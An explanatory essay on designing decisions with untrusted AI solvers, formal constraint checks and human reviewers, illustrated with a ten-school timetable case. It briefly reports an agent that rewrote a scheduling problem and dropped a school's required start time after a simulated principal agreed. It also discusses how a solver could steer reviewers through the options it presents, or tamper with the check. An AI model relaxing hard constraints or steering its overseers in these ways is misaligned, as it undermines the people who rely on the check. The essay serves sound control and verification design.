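# Formal checks for hard constraints, human judgment for the rest: designing decisions made with untrusted AI solvers

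## A solver, a formal check and a human decision

Many practical decisions require a large number of choices that together satisfy a set of rules, as when a hospital assigns nurses to shifts or a school district sets the hours of its schools. These problems quickly become too large to solve by hand, and artificial intelligence (AI) systems now propose answers to many of them. The people affected by an answer often cannot inspect how the system reached it, and they have no assurance that the system optimizes for their goals.

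One way to use an untrusted AI system is to divide the decision. An AI *solver* searches for answers, and nobody assumes that it shares its users' aims. A separate *check* then tests each answer against *hard constraints*, which are machine-testable conditions that every acceptable answer must meet. An answer that meets them all is a *passing option*, and the passing options together form the *feasible set*. A person, the *reviewer*, considers everything else that matters to the decision, called the *remainder*, and accepts an option, rejects it or chooses among several. This arrangement is attractive because, for many hard problems, testing an answer takes far less work than finding one.

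### Ten schools, three start times

*Let's Have a Conversation* (Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin, 2026) tests how well AI agents help people choose a school timetable, using a case small enough to follow by hand. The case is a simplified version of a problem from the San Francisco Unified School District, where principals, parents and officials used interactive software to redesign school hours. It has ten schools with a total of 5,857 pupils, from pre-kindergarten to high school. The schools now open at six different times between 8:00 and 9:30 a.m., and each has to move to a standard time of 7:50, 8:40 or 9:30. This gives 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible timetables.

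The case has a single hard constraint, which is that each school gets exactly one start time. To put this in a form that a machine can test, Drossman and colleagues define a variable x(q, t) for every school q and time t. It equals 1 if school q starts at time t, and 0 if it does not. The constraint is then

x(q, 7:50) + x(q, 8:40) + x(q, 9:30) = 1, for every school q.

The check consists of ten sums of three numbers each, which a computer finishes instantly. The thirty variables allow 2³⁰ settings, a little over a billion, and the check accepts only the 59,049 that describe a complete timetable.

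Passing the formal check establishes almost nothing about how good a timetable is. A timetable that opens all ten schools at 7:50 passes, even though all 5,857 pupils would travel at the same hour. As Drossman and colleagues put it, preferences and objectives belong to the decision-maker. Some aspects of quality are easy to measure. A machine can compute the largest number of pupils who start in any one slot, a rough proxy for the cost of the bus fleet, and the average change from present hours, a proxy for the disruption to families. But no formula determines how many minutes of disruption a smaller bus fleet is worth, and a parent who cannot manage a drop-off before eight will judge this differently from a transport coordinator. People often find out what they are willing to trade only when they see a concrete timetable.

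### From the problem to an action

In this constructed example, a district applies the whole design to the ten schools. Officials first write down the schools, their enrolments and current hours, the three permitted times and the hard constraint. This fixes the feasible set before any search begins.

The solver takes the statement and looks for timetables. It may be a language model, a conventional optimisation program, or a language model that runs such a program; the later steps are the same in each case. Suppose its first timetable lists Everett Middle School at both 7:50 and 8:40 and leaves another school out. The sums for these two schools are 2 and 0, so the check rejects the timetable before any person spends time on it. The rejection goes back to the solver. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) describes feedback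 that ranges from a bare "try again" to a full list of what is wrong. The solver tries again until a timetable passes or it reaches a limit on attempts.

Nobody can compare 59,049 timetables, so the reviewer sees a few, called the *option set*. The reviewer also receives a *scope statement*, a plain account of what the check covered and what it did not. Here it might read: "Every school has exactly one permitted start time. The check did not consider bus capacity, siblings at different schools or after-school care." The reviewer, perhaps an official who has heard from principals and parents, weighs the matters the check did not consider and picks a timetable. The district then publishes the new hours and rebooks its buses.

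The reviewer may also reject every option, so the design has to specify a *fallback* for that case. The district might ask the solver for new options, refer the matter to a committee, or keep the present hours. A fallback can itself fail the check, as the present hours would here. The ten schools open at six different times, none earlier than 8:00, and at most two of those times (8:40 and 9:30) are on the permitted list. At least four schools would therefore keep a start time that the new rules forbid. If the reviewer cannot accept the fallback, they are not really free to reject the options.

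### Why checking can cost less than finding

The single constraint in the ten-school case is so easy that any competent solver meets it on the first attempt. A constructed extension better shows the gap between checking a timetable and finding one. In this extension, certain pairs of schools share buses and so may not start at the same time. A program checks a timetable by comparing the two start times in each pair. With a hundred schools, there are at most 4,950 pairs to compare but 3¹⁰⁰ possible timetables, a 48-digit number.

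Clever methods avoid trying all of these, and many real instances are easy. But the extended problem is the same as colouring the points of a network with three colours so that no two linked points match. This problem, known as graph colouring, is NP-complete. A program can check a proposed answer quickly, but no known method finds an answer quickly in every large case.

Planning problems, in which the answer is a sequence of actions, are similar. A plan is valid if each action is possible in the situation where it occurs and the final situation meets the goal, so a validator can check the plan by replaying it once from the start. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) reports a 1,729-step plan from OpenAI's GPT-5. Finding a plan that long can mean exploring an enormous number of sequences, while replaying it takes 1,729 steps.

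Checking is easier than solving when the solver provides an answer to test, but not for every claim it may make. If the solver reports that no timetable satisfies the constraints, there is no timetable to test, and the claim needs its own proof. In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026), language-model systems were given fifty planning tasks, ten of them impossible, and recognised the impossible ones in under 10% of episodes. The four models included older ones such as Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, so the best systems may do better. A claim that a timetable is the *best* available also needs its own proof, since checking the constraints does not show whether a better timetable exists.

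Some checks also take a lot of work to build. Kambhampati and colleagues point out that a simulator can serve as the check, but someone has to write the simulator.

### Using a solver without trusting it

The design tests each answer as it arrives, rather than relying on a proof that the solver always produces acceptable answers. Exact verification does not scale to the largest neural networks, and even fairly simple properties of a network are NP-complete to decide in the worst case.

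In logic, a procedure is *sound* if everything it lets through is correct, and *complete* if it finds an answer whenever there is one. In a loop of solver and check, soundness depends only on the check, while completeness depends on the solver. Kambhampati and colleagues had language models plan with a validator that returned errors, and within fifteen rounds the models solved 82% of tasks in a standard block-stacking domain and 70% in a logistics domain. When the researchers disguised the names of objects and actions in the blocks domain, the success rate fell to about 10%, but every plan that came out of the loop had still passed the validator. A weak or hostile solver can waste time and leave problems unsolved, but it cannot get a timetable with a missing school past a correct check, as long as it cannot tamper with the check or the data that the check reads.

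Kambhampati and colleagues argued against letting the solver, or a second AI model, do the checking, based on experiments with GPT-4 on graph colouring. GPT-4 was no better at verifying colourings than at producing them, and criticising its own attempts made the results worse because it passed over correct colourings it had found by luck. That evidence is now dated, and a newer study had a different result. *Which Decisions Live in the Provable Layer?* (2026), a clinical preprint that has not been peer reviewed, compares ways of checking whether a set of medical rules could ever break a stated safety property. On 832 such items, a frontier language model and a formal verifier each found all 612 violations without a false alarm.

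The case for a formal check now depends less on accuracy than on speed and the kind of result. The verifier took about 3 milliseconds per item, while the model took 5.9 seconds. The verifier also returned either a proof covering every possible input or a concrete counterexample, while the model returned a verdict with no guarantee. A formal check also suits the design described here because a model acting as judge would be one more system that people have to trust without being able to inspect.

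### Where the design comes from

Computer scientists have long built programs whose output others can verify without trusting the program. A *certifying algorithm* returns evidence along with its answer. For example, a program might decide whether the points of a network can be split into two groups so that every link runs from one group to the other. If they can, it returns the groups, and if not, it can return a closed loop with an odd number of links, which makes such a split impossible. A much simpler program can then confirm the result. George Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997) applied the same idea to software from untrusted sources. The producer ships a program with a formal proof that it obeys the safety rules of the computer that will run it, and that computer checks the proof before running the program. The check works regardless of who wrote the program or how they found the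 proof.

Kambhampati and colleagues brought the pattern to large language models (LLMs) under the name LLM-Modulo. An LLM proposes plans and a bank of "critics" evaluates them. Hard critics test correctness, such as whether the timing works or the resources suffice, and a plan counts as a solution once it passes them all. Soft critics judge style and how well a plan fits preferences, and may themselves be LLMs. People help write the model of the domain and clarify the problem, but they stay out of the loop because it would take too much of their time. The design with a reviewer keeps that division of labour inside the loop, but at the end a person rather than a soft critic judges what the hard critics don't test.

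*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes the most ambitious version, *guaranteed safe AI*, which combines a specification of acceptable effects, a mathematical model of the world, and a verifier that produces a proof or a bound on the probability of harm. The guarantee does not depend on how the AI system was built or whether anyone can interpret it. The world model is needed because many constraints concern consequences. A timetable shows whether each school has one start time, but whether forty buses will be enough (a constructed example) depends on routes and traffic, and a check of that condition is only as good as the model that predicts them.

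By 2026, the claim in Kambhampati's title no longer fitted the strongest models. Corrêa and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of 360 planning tasks, while the best conventional planner solved 234, though they still ran every plan through a separate validator. The near-term aims of guaranteed safe AI have meanwhile narrowed. *Safeguarded AI*, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple launched at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), has turned towards general verification tools and cybersecurity.

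### What the check leaves open

In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann observes that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust concentrates in the specifications and the assumptions around them. This makes it important for a designer to choose carefully which requirements to check formally and which to leave to the human reviewer. The timetable that opens every school at 7:50 passes the formal check because no constraint rules it out. A limit on the number of pupils per slot would exclude it, but would also exclude other timetables the reviewer could have chosen, perhaps including one that families would have preferred.

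Which passing timetables the reviewer sees matters just as much. Five timetables are less than 0.01% of the 59,049, so whoever picks the five has already made most of the decision. If the solver picks them, it can leave out timetables the reviewer would have preferred, and so pursue its own aims without breaking any constraint.

Someone also has to establish whether the official is really reviewing the timetable. An official who has only a minute, sees that the timetable passed the formal check and has no acceptable fallback will approve nearly anything. The human step then adds little judgment, and if the timetable goes wrong, the official may become what the anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a *moral crumple zone*, a person who is blamed for a system's failure despite having had little control over it.

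## Deciding what to make a hard constraint and what to leave to people

A consideration that is not a hard constraint belongs to the remainder, either as a *soft preference* or as an *unformalised* consideration. A machine measures a soft preference and the solver tries to improve it, but the check never rejects an answer because of it. An unformalised consideration has no usable measure, so the reviewer judges it directly. In both cases, people decide how much the consideration matters.

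*Constraint-Driven Context Engineering* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar line between hard constraints, which are mandatory, and soft ones, which allow exceptions or give way to other considerations. When an AI system drafts a patient's care plan, for example, binding clinical requirements can be hard constraints, while optional handbooks only guide the system.

The soft role depends on an older idea, that a system can automate part of a task and leave the rest to people. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) offers a framework for deciding which functions to automate and how far. It distinguishes four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. Each can have its own level of automation, from fully manual to fully automatic. In the ten-school case, a computer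 can add up how many pupils start at 8:40 while a person decides whether the total is acceptable, which makes the total a soft preference. For the rule that each school has one start time, the computer can also do the selecting, by rejecting timetables that break the rule.

Many people seem to want this kind of split. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 US adults, who often wanted AI to do much of a task while people kept oversight or the final say. The survey covered personal tasks such as booking travel, so it is weak evidence about public decisions.

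### Listing everything that matters

The work starts with listing everything that matters to the decision, before anyone asks what a machine could test. Otherwise the list tends to include only what the district already has data on.

No group can write this list alone. Delarue, Lian and Martin's *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision* describes San Francisco's redesign of its school hours, which covered all 133 schools. In a summary of that work, Lian describes a chicken-and-egg dilemma in which policymakers know the aims and constraints but cannot solve the problem, while researchers have the algorithms but lack insight into the policy. Drossman and colleagues also report that an earlier attempt to optimise school hours in Boston failed because the people affected felt excluded.

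Xu and colleagues sort constraints by whether they come from technical limits, laws, an organisation's own procedures or professional judgment, and a designer can look for constraints in each of these places. For a school timetable, they might include the range of a bus, the state's education code, a union agreement, and teachers' views on how early a five-year-old can concentrate. Professional judgment is rarely written down, so somebody has to ask for it.

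The list will still be incomplete. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares setting goals for an AI system to drafting a contract, which also requires turning intentions into terms that others can carry out. Contracts and specifications both routinely leave situations out. Xu and colleagues describe an audit office that began with fixed assessment criteria and revised them after its auditors' work with an AI model exposed inconsistencies. A district should likewise expect to revise its list once reviewers have seen some timetables.

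### Five tests for each item

The designer then puts each item on the list through five tests.

1. *Data*: a machine can decide from the data at hand whether an option meets the condition.
2. *Agreement*: the parties accept the condition, or somebody with authority over all of them has settled it.
3. *Stability*: the condition applies in the same form to every case that the check will handle.
4. *No offset*: no gain elsewhere would make a breach worthwhile.
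5. *Independence*: people can judge a breach without knowing how the option does on the other items.

An item becomes a hard constraint only if it passes all five tests. An item that fails can still become a soft preference if a machine can measure it usefully. Otherwise, it stays unformalised. The tests are a working method and have not been validated. Three of them resemble distinctions that Xu and colleagues draw between explicit and implicit constraints, predefined and changing ones, and hard and soft ones.

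California's law on school hours shows how an apparently simple rule can fail some of these tests. Section 46148 of the California Education Code bars high schools from starting before 8:30 a.m. and middle schools from starting before 8:00 a.m. The law exempts rural schools, but the *Late Start Report 2024* (2024) from CSBA, the state's school boards association, notes that it does not define "rural". A statewide check would therefore fail the data test until someone supplied a definition. The rule also failed the stability test at first because, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly, it took effect in July 2022, or later in districts whose existing union agreements had not expired. Neither problem affects San Francisco today, and the rule passes there.

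A condition can involve several schools and still pass the independence test. "These two schools may not share a start time" depends on both schools' hours, but anyone can see whether a timetable breaks it. A condition fails the test when the seriousness of a breach depends on something else. For example, a 7:50 start at a preschool may be tolerable if the school offers breakfast and afternoon care, but unacceptable if it does not.

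### Sorting the school timetable

The table below sorts ten items for the ten-school case. The sorting is a constructed example, and another district could reasonably place some items differently.

| Item | Tests it fails | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Each school has exactly one start time | None | Hard constraint |
| High schools start no earlier than 8:30 | None, where the law requires it | Hard constraint |
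| Middle schools start no earlier than 8:00 | None, where the law requires it | Hard constraint |
| Size of the bus fleet | Agreement, no offset | Soft preference |
| Average change from present hours | Agreement, no offset | Soft preference |
| Families with children starting at different times | No offset, independence | Soft preference |
| Young children starting at 7:50 | Agreement, no offset, independence | Soft preference |
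| Pupils' after-school jobs | Data, stability, no offset | Unformalised |
| Clashes with after-school programmes | Data, stability, independence | Unformalised |
| Fairness between parts of the city | Agreement, independence | Unformalised |

Drossman and colleagues found that the first item needs protection, even though it looks obvious. They tested an agent that could rewrite the scheduling problem in its own code. In one conversation, it suggested letting some schools go without a start time. The simulated principal, another language model, could not see the problem and agreed, and the agent then dropped the requirement for McCoppin preschool. Another version of the agent had only a small set of predefined tools. It could fix a school's hours, reweight the objectives or set a limit on one of them, but it could not leave a school out. The solver should not be able to relax any item that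 the district has made a hard constraint.

The size of the bus fleet is the item most likely to cause an argument. A district can usually hire more buses, and people can weigh the price against other things, even if a transport manager may describe the number of buses as fixed. Calculations from the enrolment figures that Drossman and colleagues publish show a wide range of options. Among timetables that respect the state's hours, the one closest to present hours changes the average school's start by 17.5 minutes but has 4,393 of the 5,857 pupils starting at 8:40. (This and later calculations treat Lawton, a K–8 school, as an elementary school.) Few people would choose either that timetable or the smallest possible fleet regardless of disruption, so the district has to find a point in between. Fleet size would become a hard constraint if a contract fixed the number of buses and the district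 had a routing program that could count the buses each timetable needs.

The district could survey pupils about after-school jobs, but jobs change during the year, and a count would give the same weight to a few hours' work for pocket money as to a job whose wages a household depends on. The reviewer can use a survey as background without turning it into a rule.

The parties may not agree on what fairness requires. One group may want equal changes, another may want equal start times, and a third may want the lightest burden for families with the fewest alternatives. A machine could easily test a rule such as "no part of the city may face an average change more than ten minutes larger than any other part", but making that rule a hard constraint would settle the dispute in favour of the first group without anyone having argued it. The district can instead show the average change in each area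 and let the reviewer compare them.

### When the constraints leave too much out

Drossman and colleagues leave the state's rules on school hours out of their simplified case. Their agent's starting timetable opens Galileo High School and Everett Middle School at 7:50 and satisfies every constraint in the model. The omission is harmless in an experiment about conversation, but in a real district this timetable would be illegal even though it passed the formal check.

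An omission becomes more serious when the solver is optimising. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about L attributes of the world and an AI system that pursues a target based on only J of them (J < L). More of each attribute is better, but resources are limited, so the system cannot increase them all at once. Each attribute also has a lowest possible value.

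Their first result is that if the system settles on a final state, every attribute left out of the target has fallen to its minimum. If one had not, the system could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the target, and score higher, so it would not have settled yet. These minimums may still be tolerable.

The second result says when it is a disaster. Two conditions together guarantee that continued optimisation of any fixed, incomplete target will eventually take the person's welfare below any level one cares to name:

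- For every level of welfare, the feasible states that reach it form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, moving far enough in any direction makes the world either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns from each attribute are one way this can come about.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall low enough to do the damage.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that recommends content online. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and overall value is the sum of the four. Because attention is limited, the squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. The best outcome is 5 of each, for a total of 20. If no amount can go below zero, a system told to maximise only revenue and engagement ends with about 7.1 of each and nothing of the other two, for a total of about 14.1.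 In their simulation, total value rises at first, levels off and then falls, so early results would look encouraging.

There are only 59,049 possible timetables, so there is a limit to how bad one can be. But the solver can still worsen things the district leaves out of its request. In a constructed example, the district bars high schools from starting at 7:50 and asks the solver only to minimise the largest number of pupils starting at once. The lowest possible peak is 1,987 pupils, and six timetables reach it. All six open Lawton and at least two of the three preschools at 7:50, which for Lawton is 100 minutes earlier than now. The district didn't ask for small children to start early, but nothing in its request prevented it.

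Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examine two remedies. One is to stop the system from changing attributes that its target leaves out, which is hard when nobody has a full list of them. The other is for a person to revise the target at regular intervals. This can guarantee improvement, but only if the system changes slowly enough between revisions and never sacrifices an omitted attribute without gaining something in return. Without the second condition, the best guarantee is the zero gain from switching the system off immediately. A designer who does not trust the solver cannot assume that this condition holds.

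For the timetable, a rough version of the first remedy is to show how much each school's hours would change from the present ones. The average change is not enough, because it can be small even when one school's hours move by 100 minutes.

### When the constraints rule out too much

Adding constraints to prevent omissions can rule out good options, and numerical caps are especially risky because they look like neutral technical limits.

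In another constructed example, the district applies the state's hours and, to control bus costs, allows no more than 2,400 pupils to start at the same time. The least disruptive timetable that passes changes the average school's start by 58.5 minutes. If the cap were 2,406, the least disruptive one would change it by only 45.5 minutes. That timetable starts Balboa High School, the Transition Training Center and both middle schools at 8:40, for a total of 2,406 pupils. Galileo and the Muir and McCoppin preschools start at 9:30, and the other three schools start at 7:50.

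The cap of 2,400 makes six pupils in the busiest slot count for more than 13 minutes of change at the average school, which probably nobody thinks they should. Because somebody chose a round number, the check rejected the better timetable before the reviewer could see it.

A cap that is far too tight is less dangerous in one respect. At 2,300, no lawful timetable would pass, so the district would know that something had to change. Jeloudar, Lo and Mentzer's *Optimization Meets Participation* (2025), a study of San Francisco's school zones, reports that ideal constraints often leave no feasible solution and that stakeholders may disagree about which ones to relax. That disagreement is awkward, but at least it is open. With the cap at 2,400, some timetables still pass, so the district has no reason to reconsider the cap.

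This difference is a reason to leave doubtful items to people and display them as measures. A reviewer who sees an early preschool start can object to it, but nobody can object to losing a timetable that a hard constraint ruled out before anyone saw it. However, every item left to people takes some of their attention, and a reviewer comparing thirty figures will miss things. If a breach would be easy to overlook and would cause severe or irreversible harm, the designer has a good reason to make the item a hard constraint, even when that narrows the choice.

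### The trade-off inside 8:30

The 8:30 rule for high schools is based on medical advice, but it also involves a trade-off between health benefits and practical obstacles. *Rural School Bus Routing and Scheduling* (2025) reports that the American Academy of Pediatrics recommends that middle and high schools start at 8:30 or later to fit adolescents' sleep patterns. It also notes that even a modest delay can improve sleep, mood and performance, which suggests that the benefit grows gradually and that 8:25 is unlikely to be much worse than 8:30. According to the same paper, the obstacles to changing start times make the recommendation impractical for many districts. INFORMS's *New Analytics Breakthrough Shows U.S. Schools Can Adopt Later Start Times* (2025) lists limited bus fleets, staffing constraints and competing family schedules among these obstacles.

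California's legislators changed the earliest start time as they weighed these considerations. The California Legislature's *Bill Text* from the 2017–18 session set 8:30 as the earliest start for both middle and high schools. The current law lets middle schools start at 8:00, half an hour earlier than the paediatricians advise. The rule applies to the school day as a whole, so a school may still offer earlier classes to a limited number of pupils.

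The rule's effect can be measured in the ten-school case. With no restriction on hours, the lowest possible peak is 1,987 pupils. Barring high schools from 7:50 leaves that minimum unchanged but cuts the number of possible timetables from 59,049 to 17,496. Barring middle schools too leaves 7,776 timetables and raises the lowest peak to 2,317, an increase of about 17%. To reach that peak, the district would have to open Lawton and the Ortega preschool at 7:50, so older pupils' extra sleep would be partly offset by younger pupils' lost sleep.

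Two reasonable rules can also combine into one that nobody chose. Everett Middle School now opens at 8:00, which the law allows. But the district permits only 7:50, 8:40 and 9:30, and the law rules out 7:50, so Everett must open at least 40 minutes later than it does now. A district that noticed this might decide to permit an 8:00 slot.

A California district should still treat the 8:30 limit as fixed, because the law has settled the agreement test and a district may not decide for itself that cheaper buses justify a breach. In a state without such a law, the same limit would fail both the agreement and no-offset tests. It would work better there as a soft preference, perhaps measured by how many high-school pupils start before 8:30 and by how many minutes. A later start does not always cost more. According to Delarue, Lian and Martin, San Francisco's redesign saved more than $5 million a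 year in transport, and INFORMS reports that it also aligned the schedule more closely with adolescent sleep.

### Rules that no gain can offset

The no-offset test separates a hard constraint from a heavily weighted preference. Lavi (2026), in *The Pre-Action Legitimacy Gap in AI Systems*, calls a rule *non-compensatory* if success on other conditions cannot make up for failing it. With n required conditions, an action a may go ahead only if

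C₁(a) = 1, C₂(a) = 1, …, Cₙ(a) = 1.

A weighted score instead adds up how well an option does on each item and accepts any total that reaches a pass mark. In a constructed example, a district gives a timetable up to 45 points for a low peak, 45 for small changes and 10 for lawful hours, and accepts any timetable that scores 80 or more. A timetable that does perfectly on the first two items but opens a high school at 7:50 scores 90 and passes. If the district raised the weight on lawful hours to 30 and reduced the others to 35 each, an unlawful timetable could score at most 70 and would always fail. As Lavi argues, weights can guarantee a rule only by acting as a hard constraint, as they do here, so it is clearer to write the constraint openly.

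Lavi's theorem is simple, and he leaves open how to choose the conditions. His paper is more useful on what to do when a condition isn't met. In his example, a platform's AI system is highly confident that it should suspend an account, but nobody has verified the context. The platform should ask for more information or pass the case to a person, rather than treat the missing condition as a slightly lower score.

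One objection to hard constraints is that real duties have exceptions. Most people think lying is wrong but would still lie to protect someone from an attacker. If almost every rule has exceptions, a rule that allows none will sometimes produce a terrible result.

Drechsler and Plump (2026), in *Formal Raising*, reply that many exceptions need not be written as exceptions. They give each ethical property a priority and compare actions from the highest priority down, choosing between two actions at the first level where they differ. Protecting life ranks above truthfulness, so their program chooses to lie to the attacker but still records the lie as a breach of truthfulness. A few properties, such as non-discrimination in their example, are strict, and the program rejects an action that breaks one if an alternative does not. If two actions tie at every level, the program reports that the model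 cannot decide, so that a person can make the choice.

This handles the lie well, but most items in a timetable remain difficult. A ranking is still non-compensatory between levels, so one breach of a higher property outweighs any number of breaches of lower ones. That suits life and truthfulness better than bus costs and family disruption, where the right answer depends on how much of each is at stake. The program also relies on someone describing each situation correctly. Drechsler and Plump acknowledge that its guarantees hold only relative to the chosen properties and the model of the world.

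The designer should write foreseeable exceptions to a hard constraint into the condition itself, as California did for rural schools and early classes. Unforeseen exceptions should go to whoever has authority over the constraint. For example, if a bridge closure left one high school with no bus that could arrive between 8:30 and noon, the district could ask the state for a temporary exemption and, if the state agreed, change the condition for that school. Neither the solver nor a hurried reviewer should be able to waive the condition. If officials keep granting exemptions from a rule the district made itself, the rule has failed the no-offset test in practice and should become a soft preference.

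## Writing the constraints, testing them and running the check

### From a sentence to a condition

Once a district has chosen its hard constraints, somebody has to turn each one into a condition that a program can test. A sample prompt from Drossman and colleagues contains a suitable rule, that Everett Middle School should not start at 7:50. With the variables from the ten-school case, this becomes

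x(Everett, 7:50) = 0.

Everett then has two possible times and the other nine schools have three each, so the rule cuts the number of timetables from 59,049 to 2 × 3⁹ = 39,366.

Even this short sentence is ambiguous. "Start" could mean the first bell for the whole school or the first class that any pupil attends. The time may also stand for another concern. In another sample conversation, the same principal says that Everett's families don't want to move to an earlier start. Everett now opens at 8:00, so the rule might instead be "no earlier than 8:00". The two versions of the rule accept the same timetables as long as the district permits only 7:50, 8:40 and 9:30. If the district added a 7:55 slot, the first version would let Everett use it and the second would not. The writer should ask the principal which version is right before the difference matters.

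The formula also depends on the other constraints. A timetable that gives Everett no start time satisfies x(Everett, 7:50) = 0, and only the separate constraint that each school has exactly one start time rejects it. The writer could instead require x(Everett, 8:40) + x(Everett, 9:30) = 1, which rejects the omission by itself. The two forms are equivalent while the one-start-time constraint is in force, but if somebody later loosened that constraint, the first form would become weaker even though nobody had edited it.

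A language model can draft formulas like these, but the solver should not have final approval over them, since it would then decide how its own work is tested. Models are also unreliable at deciding which rules a machine can test. In *Not Self-Decidable* (2026), 61% of the conditions taken from regulatory texts fell in a contested zone between machine-decidable rules and matters of judgment.

### How well people read formal rules

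A formula can be precise and still not mean what its author intended. A program cannot detect this by itself because it has only the formula, so people have to test the formula. Experiments suggest that they do this badly when they only read it.

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, tested how well people could judge rules written in signal temporal logic, a formal language for describing how something behaves over time. They gave 62 people descriptions of a simple capture-the-flag game, each with a formal rule for the robots on one team. Participants had to say whether every plan that obeyed the rule would win, some plans that obeyed it would lose, or no plan could obey it. On average they were right 45% of the time, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, compared with about 33% for random guessing.

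The participants also tended to approve the rules. They were usually right about rules that guaranteed a win, but wrong more often than right about rules that allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped once they found one winning plan, instead of considering all the plans that the rule allowed. Translating the formulas into English text or drawing them as decision trees made no significant difference to accuracy, although participants preferred the text. People who knew formal methods scored somewhat higher, but they were just as confident when they were wrong.

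In a follow-up also titled *STL*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to improve on this by having people work through examples. Before answering, some participants had to draw either three winning plans that obeyed the rule or one losing plan that did. Accuracy was 66% for those who drew plans without feedback, 67% for those who drew plans while the software flagged any that broke the rule, and 62% for those who drew nothing. The differences were not statistically significant. There were only two possible answers this time, so guessing would give 50%. People who wrongly approved a faulty rule had often drawn plans that obeyed it. They had understood the rule well enough to follow it but had not found the case where it failed.

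These tasks were harder than reading the Everett rule, and most participants were new to them, so the percentages don't estimate how often officials would misread a school timetable. The tendency to approve a rule after finding a case where it works is more relevant, because an untrusted solver may find precisely the cases where the rule fails. One of Hurley's participants took a better approach and imagined that the robot was trying to get caught. A person testing a school rule can likewise look for the worst timetable that the rule permits.

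Writing formal rules seems to be even harder than reading them. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, studied linear temporal logic, a related language with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". Two groups of students made errors in 23% and 24% of their answers when translating formulas into English, and a group of researchers made errors in 15%. When translating English into formulas, both groups of students made errors in 47% of their answers and the researchers in 28%.

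The most common writing error was leaving out "always". In this logic, a formula with no time operator applies only to the first moment. For example, a district might plan its school hours for five years and write "Everett does not start at 7:50" without "always". The check would then test only the first year, and a plan that moves Everett to 7:50 in the second year would pass. Many of the students also missed that the formal "until" requires the event it refers to to happen eventually. If the rule is "Everett keeps its present hours until the new bus depot opens", a plan in which the depot never opens breaks it. The district can avoid both problems by giving every school a separate variable for each year and writing out the years in which a rule applies.

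### Faults outside the proof

Even a correct constraint gives no protection if the software around it fails. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, spent more than eight months looking for faults in three programs that keep data consistent across several computers. The developers of all three had written machine-checked proofs of correctness. The researchers found 16 faults, none of them in the verified protocols that coordinate the computers. Eleven were in the code that connects the verified parts to the network and the disks, three were in the verification tools, and two were in specifications.

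One of the specification faults was a test that could never fail. A sample photo-sharing program was supposed to check that a photo was available whenever the post announcing it was visible, but it checked only that the post was visible, which it had already established. The other fault was that the specification of a system called IronFleet did not require a server to carry out each request only once. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to switch off the code that filtered out duplicate requests, and the program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the gap and did not count this behaviour as part of the property they had proved, though users could easily have assumed that it was.

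The most alarming fault was in a tool that ran IronFleet's verifier. If the proof program crashed, the tool read the first message it received, missed the second one reporting the crash, and reported that verification had succeeded. It would then pass any program, including one that asserted something false. The developers triggered this fault by mistakenly packaging a 64-bit proof program with 32-bit libraries.

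These were three research prototypes, so the same proportions may not hold elsewhere. The protocols had no faults, even though protocols are notoriously hard to get right, which is good evidence that formal verification works on the parts it covers. But a check on school hours also needs ordinary code to read the solver's timetable, match school names to variables, look up enrolments and report the result. For example, the solver might list "Everett MS" while the program looks for "Everett Middle School". The program would find no matching row, and therefore no breach, and would report a pass. The designer can prevent this by treating a missing row, a crash, a timeout or anything else other than an explicit pass as a failure.

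### Testing a constraint

The simplest test is to write down the expected results for a few timetables that should pass and a few that should fail, then run the check on them. For the Everett rule, three timetables are enough to start with. The one in which Everett opens at 7:50 should fail, and the ones in which it opens at 8:40 and 9:30 should pass. People who did not write the constraint should choose the cases, as Fonseca and colleagues recommend for tests of specifications, because an author who misunderstood the rule will probably repeat the mistake in the tests.

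The testers should then try cases at the boundary. California's rule lets high schools start at 8:30 but not at 8:29. If the writer mistakenly required a start *after* 8:30, no timetable in the ten-school case would reveal the mistake, because none of the three permitted times is 8:30. It would appear only if the district added an 8:30 slot and the check rejected it, so testers need to enter 8:29 and 8:30 directly. They should also test numerical caps at the boundary. The timetable from the previous section whose fullest slot has 2,406 pupils should pass a cap of 2,406 and fail a cap of 2,405.

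Another test is to have someone who has not seen the original sentence translate the formula back into plain words, then compare the two. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026), a framework for checking research results produced by AI, has people review every back-translation that only partly matches the original. If the formula did not capture what they meant, they restate the claim and start a new run, and the old run stays on record. Back-translation can easily expose a wrong school or a missing exception. It is less reliable for subtler errors, since the participants in Siu's experiment did no better with English text than with formulas.

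To check whether the sample cases can catch mistakes, someone deliberately makes a small change to the formula, called a mutation, and runs the cases again. If every case still gives the expected result, the cases do not detect that mistake. The table shows four mutations of the Everett rule, each combined with the constraint that every school has one start time.

| Formula in plain words | Timetables that pass |
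|---|---|
| Everett does not start at 7:50 (correct) | 39,366 |
| Everett does not start at 8:40 | 39,366 |
| Everett starts at 7:50 | 19,683 |
| Neither middle school starts at 7:50 | 26,244 |
| Everett does not start at 7:50, or does not start at 8:40 | 59,049 |

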